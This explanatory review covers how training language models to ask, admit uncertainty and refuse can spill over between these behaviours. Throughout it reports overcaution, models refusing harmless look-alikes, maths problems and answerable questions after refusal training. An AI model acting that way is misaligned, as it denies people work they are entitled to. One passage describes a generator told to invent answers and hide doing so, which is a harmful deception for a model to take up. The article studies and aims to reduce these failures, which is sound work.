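# Training language models to ask, to admit limits and to decline: what happens when one signal teaches all three

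## Three reasons a model does not do what it is asked

Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text to predict the next word. Developers then train the models further to follow some instructions and not others. Non-compliance is any response that does not do what the user asked. A model may ask the user a question first, say that it lacks the answer or the tools, or decline because the request would cause harm. Training data and tests often label all three as "refusal" and reward them alike. Training aimed at one kind of non-compliance could therefore change another kind too, an effect called spillover.

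A model could reply "I'm sorry, I can't help with that" when asked for the release date of the film *Casino Royale*, the name of the person who wrote the novel *Starlight Reverie*, or a tutorial on picking the lock of a front door. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa, 2026) pairs each of these requests with a similar one that a model should simply answer: a question about the 2006 film *Casino Royale*, a question about who wrote *Pride and Prejudice*, and a request for a tutorial on drafting a weekly meal plan.

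The film question has no single answer because a 1967 spoof and a 2006 thriller share the title. A good response is to ask which film the user means or to give both dates. The model may well have learned both dates, but the question lacks a detail that the user could add in one word.

Suppose a user asks who wrote the novel *Starlight Reverie*, which is an invented title. The model should reply that it has no record of such a novel and name no author, since any name would be a guess. Rewording the question would not help much, but a library catalogue or a web search would show whether the book exists. A model can also lack a tool it needs. *Refusal Tokens* (Jain, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model without web access that receives a link to summarise; with a browsing tool, the request becomes an ordinary one. Some questions can't be answered whatever the model can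 look up. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, lists one about the fastest form of transport in 2050.

The model has everything it needs to write the lock-picking tutorial. A good response declines openly and perhaps suggests calling a locksmith. A clearer question or a search engine would not remove the reason for declining, and better tools may even strengthen it. Lock-picking is a mild case, and a user who turns out to be a trainee locksmith may deserve an answer. That information would show that the objection did not apply, but the model did not need it to write the tutorial.

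Developers' own rules make similar distinctions. In the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave, OpenAI (2025) recommended that a model ask clarifying questions when it might misread the user's goals, and express uncertainty when it might make mistakes in a task it has understood. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) list a later addition from August 2026 under the heading "Be clear about capabilities and limits". Anthropic's constitution for Claude covers objections in a passage that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*. Under that passage, Claude may decline without giving its reasons, but it should make clear that it is not helping.

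In uncertainty-driven non-compliance, a model holds back because the request is unclear or because it lacks the knowledge or means to fulfil it. It may make a clarification request, asking the user about missing or ambiguous information before answering. It may also decline to answer because it has no reliable basis for doing so, which is called epistemic abstention, or respond to a capability limit, something it cannot do, such as opening a file without a file tool. In objection-driven non-compliance, or safety refusal, the model could comply but holds back because it should not.

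Swapping the responses causes problems. If the model apologizes in reply to the film question, the user doesn't get a date that the model could have given after one more word from them. If the model asks the would-be lock-picker "What kind of lock?", it implies that it will help once it has the details.

### Classifications in use

Wen and colleagues define abstention as "the refusal to answer a query" and group the reasons for it into three perspectives. The query perspective covers requests that are ambiguous, incomplete or about things no one could know. The model knowledge perspective concerns how confident the model can be in its answer, and the human values perspective concerns safety, privacy, fairness and similar issues. *Casino Royale*, *Starlight Reverie* and the lock fall under one perspective each because Itai and colleagues based their examples on this scheme.

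The survey also writes the scheme as functions with values between 0 and 1. For a request x and a response y, a(x) is how far the request can be answered, c(x, y) is the model's confidence in the response, and h(x, y) is how well the request and response accord with human values. A refusal function r(x, y) combines the three. It equals 1, full abstention, if any of them is 0, and 0, a plain answer, if all of them are 1. For all other cases, the system's designer chooses a rule, and the result can be a partial abstention, such as an answer with a caveat. A request too unclear to answer (a = 0) and a plainly harmful one (h = 0) both give r = 1, so nobody can tell from r alone why the model abstained.

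The survey's categories also do not match the divide between uncertainty and objection. The survey places the question "Can you promise to keep my secrets?" under human values, although an answer would hardly endanger anyone. The problem is that the user treats the model as a person.

In *Cannot or Should Not?*, von Recum, Schnabl and colleagues (2024) used refusals in public training datasets to separate what a model cannot do from what it should not do, and divided these two groups into 16 categories. A request that leaves out necessary context, such as one to fix a program without the code, counts as "cannot". The film and the novel therefore both count as "cannot", and the distinction is close to the one between uncertainty-driven and objection-driven non-compliance.

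A single request can fall on both sides, however. Von Recum and colleagues give the example of a user who asks a text-only model for a graphic image. The model cannot produce images, and the content would break the rules even if it could. They therefore allow several labels for one refusal, and argue that for almost any set of categories someone could construct a request that belongs to all of them. If the model later gained an image tool, only the first reason would disappear, so a training label that mentioned only the missing tool would no longer give a reason to refuse.

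CoCoNot, a dataset that Faeze Brahman and colleagues published in 2024, sorts requests that a model should not simply fulfill into five categories and 26 subcategories. Incomplete requests leave out something the model needs, as in "What causes the symptoms?" Indeterminate requests have no settled answer. Unsupported requests call for an ability the model lacks, safety requests would cause harm, and humanizing requests treat the model as a person, for instance by asking its opinion on climate change. The dataset also includes contrast examples, which resemble these requests but which the model should answer. They help detect over-refusal, where a model refuses a request it should have fulfilled. Other researchers have built separate benchmarks for over-refusal.

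Jain and colleagues, who train and test models on CoCoNot, found its humanizing category hard to separate from the rest. Many of the requests in that category are for stock tips. A model could withhold them because it has no live market data, because it cannot see the user's portfolio, or because financial advice carries risks. Missing data is a capability limit and risky advice is a reason to object, so the category involves both.

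Researchers also disagree over whether a clarification request is abstention. Wen and colleagues treat asking the user for more information as a step that may follow abstention. *Abstain-R1* (2026), which describes a small model trained to recognise questions it cannot reliably answer, also places clarification after abstention, using the term "post-refusal clarification". Itai and colleagues instead treat a clarification request as a way of declining. One of their test questions asks when "the bill" was introduced to the Pledge of Allegiance, without saying which bill. A model whose internal activations they had altered asked the user to specify, and they describe this as appropriately declining.

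The judge prompt in *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) defines abstention even more broadly, to include responses that note a question's ambiguity and then answer every reading. By that rule, a reply that notes the ambiguity and gives both release dates of *Casino Royale* is an abstention, though most users would call it an answer. A clarification request is non-compliance in the sense that the model has not yet done what the user asked, but unlike a refusal, it leaves the request open.

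### How training teaches a model to hold back

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model on good responses to many requests, written by people or another model. The training makes those responses more probable, word by word. For InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model from OpenAI, the fine-tuning dataset had about 13,000 prompts, according to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write and compare responses, and asked them to skip a request if the task was very unclear. Clarifying questions would often have been the right response to those requests, so the rule probably kept examples of them scarce.

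Pairwise preference data requires less from the people who produce it. A labeller sees two responses to the same request and marks the better one. The InstructGPT contractors ranked four to nine responses at a time, which yields six to 36 pairs per request. The dataset stores each pair as a request x, a preferred response y_w and a rejected response y_l. One labeller may prefer "I can't help with that" to a lock-picking tutorial, and another may prefer it to an answer that makes up a novelist. The dataset records both choices in the same form, with no field for the reason.

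A reward model turns such choices into scores. It is a model that takes a request and a response and returns a single number, r(x, y). (This r is a score for quality and has nothing to do with the survey's refusal function.) To fit it, developers commonly use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952. Under this formula, the probability that people prefer response y₁ to response y₂ is

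$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a lead of 2 points gives 88%. Training minimises the loss −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)), which shrinks as the preferred response's score rises relative to the rejected one's. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still gives the loss in this form. Because the loss depends only on the difference between scores, adding the same amount to every score for one request changes nothing, so the comparisons teach the reward model only which response to that request is better. Reinforcement learning then trains the language model to produce high-scoring responses, with a penalty for drifting too far from the fine-tuned model it started as.

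Direct preference optimization, or DPO, does without the separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, began from the known best solution to the reinforcement learning problem. It takes the starting model's probability for each response, multiplies it by exp(r(x, y)/β), where β sets the strength of the penalty, and rescales the results so that they sum to 1. Solving this for the reward gives β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) plus a term that depends only on the request, where π is the model in training and π_ref the starting model. Both responses in a pair answer the same request, so the extra term cancels in the Bradley-Terry formula. What remains is a loss on the language model itself:

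$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

Each update makes the preferred response more probable and the rejected one less probable, and the change is largest for pairs that the model currently ranks in the wrong order. There is no explicit reward function to adjust, so developers who want to treat asking, abstaining and declining differently have to build the difference into the pairs or change the loss.

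### Four places where the reasons merge

A pooled signal is a label, reward or judgement that records only whether the model refused, not why. Pooling can happen in the data label, the wording of the response, the reward or the evaluator. The model still receives the full text of the request, so it could in principle learn to treat an unclear question differently from a dangerous one. But a pooled signal does not penalize the model for treating them alike, and experiments are needed to find out whether models separate the two anyway.

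Labels are the clearest example. Jain and colleagues put a marker in front of each training response, and tried both a single refusal marker for all five CoCoNot categories and a separate marker for each. With the single marker, the response to a question about the distant future gets the same marker as the response to a request for help with a crime.

The text of a response can have the same effect without any tags. Wen and colleagues describe one training set in which "I don't know" replaces a model's wrong or uncertain answers, and another in which unsafe prompts get fixed refusal sentences. Those wordings differ, but if both kinds of example open with the same apology, supervised fine-tuning makes the same first words more probable after quite different requests. The opening can strongly influence the rest of the response. In tests by Jain and colleagues, a judge counted 1,019 of the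 1,048 responses that began with the single refusal marker as refusals. An ordinary apology may have less influence than a marker trained for the purpose.

A reward does not distinguish between a model's reasons for refusing if every justified refusal earns the same score. The InstructGPT contractors noted separately whether a response contained made-up facts, gave harmful advice or failed to follow the instruction, but the reward model learned only from their rankings. A single score can still depend on the reason if designers build that in. The training in *Abstain-R1*, for example, rewards the model for abstaining and for then giving a correct clarification.

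The evaluator, today often another language model, reads finished responses and counts the refusals. *AbstentionBench* (2025), a benchmark of unanswerable questions, uses a judge prompt that counts "I don't know", expressions of high uncertainty and remarks on faults in the question all as abstention. Itai and colleagues adopted this prompt for all three reasons, recording 1 if the model abstained and 0 if it did not. A model that used to ask which *Casino Royale* the user meant and now apologises instead would therefore get the same score. Itai and colleagues limit the problem by keeping a separate test set of 128 pairs for each reason. This tells them why the model should abstain on a given request, but the score does not show whether it abstained in a fitting way.

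Another problem is that a judge can mislabel qualified answers. Jain and colleagues compared their judge's labels with their own on 150 responses, and the two agreed about 91% of the time. In 12 of the 13 disagreements, the judge had counted a qualified answer as compliance where the CoCoNot rubric called for "refusal". If developers use such a judge to filter training data or assign rewards, its mistakes carry over into the next model's training.

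## How one training signal can spread a behaviour to cases it was not meant for

A pooled signal can spread a behaviour in two ways. First, if every refusal gets the same reward, a developer who raises that reward to stop harmful answers also rewards the model more for refusing ordinary questions. Second, training can generalise the behaviour, because all of a model's responses depend on the same parameters. An update that makes an apology more probable after one request can therefore make it more probable after others.

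### One reward for every refusal

Suppose reinforcement learning gives a model 1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong answer and a constant r for any refusal. If the model's answer is correct with probability p, answering earns on average

$$p \cdot 1 + (1-p) \cdot (-1) = 2p - 1$$

Refusing always earns r. The model therefore does best to refuse when r is larger than 2p − 1, which is the same as

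$$p < \frac{r+1}{2}$$

If refusing earns r = 0, answering is better only when the model's chance of being right is above 50%. *Starlight Reverie* does not exist, so naming any author for it earns −1, and refusing is better. Naming the author of *Pride and Prejudice* earns close to 1 on average, so answering is better. A fixed reward for refusing works well for both questions, and researchers have trained models to abstain with three-valued rewards of this kind.

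By contrast, if the model is 95% confident of getting the lock-picking tutorial right, writing it earns an expected 2 × 0.95 − 1 = 0.9, while refusing earns 0, so training would push the model to comply. To make the model refuse, a developer who can adjust only r, the reward for abstaining, has to raise it above 0.9. The model then does best to abstain on every ordinary question it is less than 95% sure of. For example, if it has a 90% chance of getting a question right, answering earns 0.8 on average and refusing earns more than 0.9.

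The problem gets worse as models improve. When a model can fulfil a harmful request with certainty, complying earns a reward of 1, so the reward for refusing, r, would have to exceed 1 to make it refuse. Refusing would then earn more than answering on every question. Lowering r to reduce this excess caution brings the harmful answers back. No single value of r serves both purposes, because r sets a threshold on the model's confidence, which doesn't depend on whether a request is harmful.

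The same reward helps little with the film question. A model that guesses between the two *Casino Royale* dates with even odds of being right earns 0 on average, so any r above 0 makes not guessing the better choice. But if the scorer counts a clarification request as a refusal, asking which film the user means earns the same reward as declining to answer.

This derivation assumes that the reward scores a harmful answer only for correctness. A developer could remove the conflict by instead giving −1 for any compliance with a harmful request and leaving r at 0. The reward would then depend on whether the request is harmful, so it would no longer ignore the reason for refusing. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) also describes a reward that depends on the type of request. On harmless prompts, it averages the scores of a helpfulness reward model and a language model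 judge that discourages refusals.

Even that reward can fail to distinguish between different reasons for not answering a harmless request. The judge scores responses from 1, for a direct answer, to 5, for a shutdown that blocks even safe related requests. Hedging scores 2 and a clear "can't/won't" scores 3. An honest "I can't open links" would presumably score 3, the same as a needless refusal to explain how to kill a computer process.

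### What a reward model can learn from the request

The main objection to this argument is that developers who train on preferences usually train a reward model rather than choose a fixed reward. The model's input includes the request, so it can give different rewards to responses that share a label. For example, it can score "I can't help with that" highly after the lock-picking request and poorly after a question about Jane Austen.

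Reward models pick up information about the prompt. In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) used them to select the highest-scoring 30% of responses from a pool covering many prompts. They then subtracted from each score the average score of other responses to the same prompt, which doesn't change the ranking within a prompt. With the adjusted scores, the selected responses were less helpful for all six of their main reward models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points on a 0-to-4 scale. The subtracted averages therefore contained information about which prompts had good responses.

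*Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (2025) reports that, on reasoning tasks, deleting the question generally disturbed reward models' scores less than deleting parts of the solution. However, a worked solution often repeats much of the question, so a reward model can do without the question itself. A refusal such as "I can't help with that" contains nothing about the request, so a reward model that ignored the request could score the refusal only on its wording.

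A small example shows why preference labels may not determine which of these a reward model learns. Suppose it scores a refusal u points above an answer on every request, and a further v points above if the request is harmful. Pairs from harmful requests constrain only the sum u + v, so a reward model with u = 3 and v = 0 fits them exactly as well as one with u = −1 and v = 4. Both score a refusal to the would-be lock-picker 3 points above an answer, which under the Bradley-Terry formula means a 95% chance that people prefer the refusal. On the question about *Pride and Prejudice*, that chance is still 95% under the model with v = 0, but 27% under the one with v = 4.

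If the dataset contains pairs in which a plain answer beats a refusal, those pairs would rule out u = 3. However, pairs in which "I can't help with that" beats an answer that invents a novelist are consistent with a high u, even though people preferred the refusal for a reason unrelated to harm. The objection is therefore right that a reward model *can* separate the reasons, but it may generalise from the wording of a refusal instead of the reason for it. The same is true of the language model itself.

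### How an update on one prompt reaches another

Training changes a model's parameters in small steps. For each example, the training program computes a gradient, which gives the direction to move the parameters to make the desired response more probable. The model also uses these parameters to respond to other prompts, so each step changes those responses too.

Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, used an existing formula for this effect to explain over-refusal. When a model trains on prompt x with response y, the log-probabilities of its responses to another prompt x′ change by approximately

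$$\Delta \log \pi(\cdot \mid x') \approx -\eta \, \mathcal{A}(x') \, \mathcal{K}(x', x) \, \mathcal{G}(x, y)$$

Here η is the step size. G describes which tokens, or pieces of words, the training example makes more or less probable. K, the kernel, is built from products of the two prompts' gradients and measures how similarly the model's outputs on those prompts depend on its parameters. A converts the resulting changes in the model's raw scores into changes in log-probability on x′. Training on x has little effect on the model's output on x′ when K is close to zero, but when K is large, a response that becomes more probable after x also becomes more probable after x′.

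One of the harmful prompts used by Lu and colleagues asks about "terminating people I don't like". Training the model to refuse it makes the first words of a refusal more probable. The model's response to a harmless question about how to eliminate jobs at a company may depend on many of the same parameters, so a refusal may become more probable there too. Lu and colleagues analysed only the first token of the response because it strongly affects whether the model refuses.

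Researchers fine-tuned three models on 20,000 ordinary examples from Alpaca, a public instruction dataset, and 1,000 harmful prompts paired with refusals. After training, the two larger models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, responded safely to more than 90% of harmful prompts, but they also refused more than 20% of harmless prompts that sounded dangerous. In the smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, the probability of refusing even a request to describe how a hurricane forms rose to about 10% early in training, while in the larger models it changed only slightly.

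The team measured the kernel on 25 harmful prompts, 25 harmless look-alikes and 25 ordinary prompts. The similarity between the harmful prompts and the look-alikes started high and stayed high throughout ordinary fine-tuning, so each refusal example kept affecting the model's responses to both groups. These results are averages over small groups, and the team approximated the kernel using only the most probable tokens and a subset of the parameters, because the full calculation is too large for models of this size.

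An intervention supports the account more strongly than the correlation does. Before safety training, Lu and colleagues added a short stage that pushed the model's internal activations for harmful prompts and look-alikes apart, which lowered the measured kernel similarity. After the same safety training, the 7-billion-parameter model answered 71% of the harmless prompts in OR-Bench, a benchmark for over-refusal, compared with 34% without the extra stage. Its safety score went from 95% to 94%. Adding look-alikes with good answers to the ordinary training data helped less, reaching 53%. The extra stage also lowered accuracy on several tests of knowledge by a few points.

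Their measure of refusals adds up the probabilities of a fixed list of openings, which includes "I'm just an AI, I don't have access to" alongside apologies and statements that something is illegal. A rise in the measure could therefore partly reflect more claims of a capability limit, which it cannot separate from safety refusals.

Correct labels do not remove the pull. Chen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models*, trained three models on harmful prompts with refusals, ordinary prompts with answers and look-alikes with answers. For each look-alike they tracked a margin, the log-probability of a refusal minus that of the helpful answer. To a first approximation, a step on the harmful examples changes this margin by

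$$\eta \, \langle g_{\text{refuse}} - g_{\text{help}}, \; \bar{g}_{\text{harmful}} \rangle$$

where g_refuse and g_help are the gradients for refusing and answering the look-alike, and ḡ_harmful is the average gradient of the harmful examples. If the harmful examples' gradient overlaps more with that for refusing, the margin moves towards refusal.

Chen and colleagues tested a condition that guarantees such a move if the step is small enough. It held for 70% to 84% of held-out look-alikes, depending on the model and the stage of training. However, the predicted changes in the margin correlated only weakly with the actual changes (0.24 to 0.37), so the theory predicts the direction of a change better than its size. The researchers also say that the mechanism it describes need not be the only cause of over-refusal.

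Correctly labelled examples can also outweigh the pull towards refusal. Before training, the average margin on look-alikes favoured refusal in all three models, at 0.16 to 0.22. Ordinary fine-tuning with correctly labelled look-alikes lowered it to between −0.08 and −0.09, which favours answering. Removing the part of the look-alikes' updates that overlapped with the harmful examples lowered it by a further 0.03 to 0.06, so most of the improvement came from the correctly labelled examples.

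### Harmless parts of harmful requests

The kernel measures how similar two prompts are but does not show what makes them similar. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, looked for the cause in the text of the training prompts. A user who asks for help making a fake testimonial video mentions deception, but also mentions creating a video and endorsing a product, and may begin with "Can you help me". Training pairs all of these elements with a refusal, and the paper calls the harmless ones refusal triggers.

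To isolate them, the researchers had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, rewrite each harmful training prompt to remove the harmful intent while keeping as much of the rest as possible. For example, a request to break into a filing cabinet and steal documents became a request to open one and retrieve documents legally. They kept a rewritten prompt only if GPT-4o would answer it. GPT-4o then produced three more versions, each less similar to the original. The last version dropped the filing cabinet, leaving only a question about how to obtain documents safely from an office.

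The researchers fine-tuned a version of Llama 3 whose makers had removed most of its refusals, giving harmful examples a weight of 0.2 and ordinary ones 0.8. Before training, the model refused fewer than 4% of the prompts at every level of similarity. After training, it refused 71% of both the closest versions and those at the first level of rewording, 64% at the second level and 45% at the third. When the researchers trained it on harmful examples alone, it refused at least 96% at every level, so similarity hardly mattered when the data contained only refusals.

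A second test, on Llama 2, gave a less clear result. Refusals also fell as the wording moved away from the original, but the untrained model already showed part of this decline, refusing 22% of the closest versions and 3% of the most distant. As the account predicts, harmless questions that a trained Llama 2 refused had internal activations closer to those of the triggers than questions it answered. This does not show that the similarity caused the refusals.

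The choice of harmless training examples had a large effect. Xue and colleagues compared about 22,000 Alpaca examples with 248 matched examples that they built from the triggers. The modified Llama 3 refused 96% of grade-school maths problems when trained with the Alpaca examples, but only 1% when trained with the matched ones. On a difficult set of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, refusals fell from almost 100% to 59%, still far above the 17% before training. The matched examples left the model somewhat less safe than the Alpaca examples did. On one set of harmful prompts, the share that got through rose from 1% to 8%, compared with 86% before any safety training.

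The spread to maths problems is striking because they have so little in common with harmful requests, but it did not occur under every method. With reinforcement learning and Alpaca as the ordinary data, the model refused no maths problems but still refused 98% of the hard look-alikes. How far refusal spreads seems to depend on the training method as well as the examples. The researchers counted refusals by searching for typical phrases, so these figures may miss polite evasions or count some useful answers as refusals.

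### The refusal sentence and its explanation

In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) kept the prompts fixed and varied the responses, whereas Xue and colleagues varied the prompts. Many safety examples open with a standard refusal such as "Sorry, but I can't help with that request" and then explain what is wrong with the request. Kim and Kim separated the refusal statement from this explanation, or rationale.

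The experiments used four base models, which had not yet been trained to follow instructions, so that earlier safety training would not affect the results. Each model was trained on 1,024 ordinary examples and 256 harmful prompts. The harmful prompts were the same in every run, and only the form of the response changed. The table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B on harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, from the XSTest benchmark, and on harmful prompts from the MaliciousInstruct benchmark.

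| Response to harmful training prompts | Harmless look-alikes answered | Harmful prompts answered |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal statement, then rationale | 39% | 2% |
| "Thank you for asking!", then rationale | 44% | 4% |
| Refusal statement only | 48% | 2% |
| One of 15 varied refusal statements, then rationale | 55% | 2% |
| Rationale, then refusal statement | 60% | 4% |
| Rationale only | 71% | 6% |
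| Rationale that names the requested action | 80% | 5% |

The model declined to explain how to blow up a balloon after training on statements with rationales, but after training on rationales alone it explained how and still warned against blowing up a house. The same pattern appeared in the other three models, in models with up to 72 billion parameters, and with safety sets of up to 2,048 examples.

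A likely explanation is that the fixed opening is easy to learn. The same few words follow every harmful prompt, so the model can learn to produce them in response to a single word such as "shoot", whereas an explanation of why counterfeiting is illegal only fits a request about counterfeiting. "Thank you for asking!" refuses nothing, but when it appeared before every safety response, the model answered far fewer look-alikes than with the rationale alone. This suggests that the opening's regularity matters as well as its meaning.

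Kim and Kim tested whether refusal becomes linked to single words by adding the refusal statement only to training responses whose prompts contained one chosen word. With "shoot", the share of harmless "shoot" questions that the model answered fell from 88% to 72%. The share fell from 64% to 52% for "steal", from 80% to 70% for "drug" and from 82% to 76% for "kill". Each word had only 50 test questions, so the drop for "kill" amounts to three questions. The share of "money" questions answered fell by 24 points, but most of that drop also occurred when a different word was chosen.

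Length does not explain the difference between statements and rationales. When Kim and Kim cut the rationales to one sentence, about the length of the refusal statements, models trained on the rationales still answered many more look-alikes than models trained on the statements. The pattern also appeared without training. When Kim and Kim put two safety examples in the prompt of the base Llama model, it answered 81% of look-alikes if the examples contained only rationales and 52% if they also contained refusal statements. The kernel account concerns changes to parameters, so it cannot explain that result on its own.

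Without the refusal statement, a response that explains why something is dangerous may not tell the user that the model is declining. Anthropic's constitution requires Claude to tell users when it declines. Moving the statement to the end of the response, instead of dropping it, still avoids many of the false refusals.

### From safety to uncertainty

The kernel measurements, the refusal triggers and the comparison of statements with rationales all come from studies of safety training. None of the three teams trained a model to ask a question or admit ignorance, so applying their results to non-compliance driven by uncertainty is an inference.

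The inference is reasonable because the kernel formula does not include the reason for a response. If "I'm sorry, I can't help with that" is the target after both the lock-picking request and the question about *Starlight Reverie*, training on each example makes that sentence more probable after similar prompts. And if a fixed opening spreads most easily, using the same one for every reason should make spillover more likely.

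The harmless look-alike prompts in these experiments share words with harmful ones, as in "How to kill a python process". A question about an unknown novel shares almost nothing with a request to pick a lock, so its kernel similarity to harmful prompts could be low, but none of the three teams measured it. The refused maths problems show that refusal can spread to prompts very different from those it was trained on. Xue and colleagues found these refusals under both kinds of supervised fine-tuning they tried, but not under reinforcement learning.

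Research on training models to say "I don't know" has found similar effects. *R-Tuning* (2023) described the learned refusal as a "meta-skill" that carries over between tasks, as intended. *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice* (2024) reported that models also began to decline questions they could answer. It attributes this partly to questions with similar internal representations receiving different labels, an answer for some and "I don't know" for others. *GRAIT* (2025) links this over-refusal to the influence of training examples on each other's gradients, much as Chen and colleagues did for safety, and weights the "I don't know" examples accordingly.

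Refusal training can spread unevenly among the questions a model gets wrong. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) distinguished two types of these questions. In the first, the wrong answers have little to do with what the model has learned about the subject, and their activations lie close together. Refusal training on these questions carried over to new ones of the same type. In the second, the wrong answers draw on real associations with the subject, and their activations are scattered. The refusal rate on test questions of this type was only 33%. Both types call for the same "I don't know", so a behaviour may not generalise even to cases where the same reason for it applies.

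Fewer studies cover both safety and uncertainty. The next section discusses an experiment in which Jain and colleagues trained models to refuse questions about recent events. In *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026), models that learned safety refusals before knowledge refusals became substantially worse at answering questions correctly, while models that learned them in the opposite order kept their accuracy. The effect of one kind of refusal training can therefore depend on what the model has already learned from the other.

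## What happens when a model is trained on one kind of non-compliance

The most direct way to look for spillover is to train a model on one kind of non-compliance and then measure the others. Jain and colleagues did this with questions about time. Some concerned events after the model's training data ended. Others, such as one about Australia's unemployment rate "last month", cannot be interpreted without knowing the date. A model should refuse both kinds because it lacks information, so these refusals are uncertainty-driven.

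### Refusing time-sensitive questions

The researchers built their training data from *Guardian* articles. Meta's Llama 3 70B wrote a question about the main event in each article and a short refusal explaining that an answer would require the current date, live information or knowledge of the future. This produced about 2,000 refusal examples. Another set of about 2,000 contrast examples came from articles from 1990 to 2020. Their questions gave exact dates and were about events within the model's training period.

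Jain and colleagues then fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on Alpaca, which contains almost no refusals, and added 20, 100, 200, 1,000 or 2,000 of the new refusals. They tested the resulting models on about 1,400 requests: 200 time-sensitive questions, general-knowledge questions from the TriviaQA dataset, and the CoCoNot requests that call for non-compliance, except those about time. Llama 3.1 70B judged whether each response was a refusal, and it agreed with human labels about 95% of the time in this setting.

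Training on the refusals alone raised the refusal rate from about 0% to 15% on trivia and from about 40% to 50% on the other CoCoNot requests. Two hundred refusal examples were enough to raise both rates.

The model refused about one in seven trivia questions, and it should have tried to answer those. The CoCoNot requests all call for some kind of non-compliance, so the extra refusals there count as an improvement, even though the model learned them from questions about dates. However, if a user forgets to paste in the code they want fixed, a refusal that cites missing live information doesn't tell them what to do next.

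Jain and colleagues report a single result for these CoCoNot requests, which include safety requests as well as unclear and unsupported ones, so the ten-point rise could come from any of these categories. They also fine-tuned the same base model on UltraChat, a dataset of conversations, without adding refusals. That model refused 69% of humanizing requests, 55% of safety requests, and 38% to 41% of requests in each of the other three categories. If the Alpaca model started from a similar pattern, refusal rates had the most room to rise in the categories that mostly concern uncertainty.

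Adding one contrast example for every refusal stopped the spread. Refusal rates no longer rose on trivia, where the increase had been harmful, or on the other CoCoNot requests, where it had been useful. All the runs in this comparison also put the refusal marker in front of refusals, so it is unclear how well contrast examples would work without it. The marker alone limited the spread when there were few refusals, but helped less as their number grew.

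To avoid summarising the news articles, the researchers had Llama 3 70B write the answers in the contrast examples. They told it to answer every question, to make up information if necessary and not to admit having done so. These examples may have taught the model trained on them to tell recent events from older ones, but they may also have taught it to answer when it doesn't know. Either lesson would lower the refusal rate on trivia.

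Jain and colleagues also tried preference training with DPO, adding about 2,000 refusals to roughly 60,000 preference pairs. The model refused 22% of the time-sensitive questions, compared with 67% after supervised fine-tuning with refusals and 12% after supervised fine-tuning without them. Because DPO taught the intended behaviour so weakly, the researchers concentrated on supervised fine-tuning. They report the DPO model's results only on time-sensitive questions, so the run gives no evidence about spillover.

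### Learning to say "I don't know"

*R-Tuning* (2023) takes questions with known answers and sorts them by whether the model already answers them correctly. Its main version trains the model to give the correct answer, followed by "I am sure" for questions it had answered correctly and "I am unsure" for the rest. The researchers trained models with 3 to 13 billion parameters this way, then tested them on questions that nobody could answer.

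The skill carried over strongly. The trained models refused 87% to 97% of questions with false premises and 96% to 99% of questions about invented concepts, similar to the one about *Starlight Reverie*. With ordinary fine-tuning instead, the same models refused at most 21% of either set, even though the prompt told them they could decline. However, every question in these sets was unanswerable, so a model that declined everything would have scored 100%.

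Later work also measured unwanted refusals. In *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5 7B with a version of the method that uses "I don't know" as the response to questions the model gets wrong. Its over-refusal rate, which is how often it refused questions that the original model could usually answer by itself, rose from 0% to 10.5%.

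The increase was larger when the prompt contained ten irrelevant documents, as can happen when a search system finds nothing useful. In this setting, over-refusal rose from 35.5% to 67.8%. The training doubled the model's overall refusal rate from 36% to 72% but did not make the model better at choosing when to refuse, since the share of its refusals that were justified hardly changed, from 51% to 52%.

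Adding irrelevant documents to the training prompts helped. When Zhou and colleagues did this, while still teaching the model to answer the questions it knew, over-refusal with irrelevant documents was 27% and the share of justified refusals rose to 68%. Unlike the original method, this gave the model examples of irrelevant documents next to questions it could answer.

In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) taught a model about its limits by rewriting the answers in an ordinary instruction dataset. They asked the base model several differently worded questions about each factual claim in a training response, and kept the claim only if the model could recall it consistently. If too little remained to answer the request, a rewriting model could replace the response with a refusal.

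They trained one version of Qwen3 4B on the original responses and another on the rewritten ones, then tested both on equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions. The table shows the share of questions each version refused. The rates for answerable questions are calculated from the precision and recall reported in the paper.

| How the unanswerable questions were made | Unanswerable: original data | Unanswerable: rewritten data | Answerable: original data | Answerable: rewritten data |
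|---|---|---|---|---|
| False premises | 57% | 64% | 12% | 23% |
| Invented concepts | 44% | 66% | 12% | 27% |
| Invented words in place of nouns | 51% | 79% | 24% | 47% |

The rewritten data made the model better at recognising unanswerable questions in all three sets, but also roughly doubled the rate of false refusals. In the false-premise set, it added more false refusals than correct ones, so overall accuracy fell slightly.

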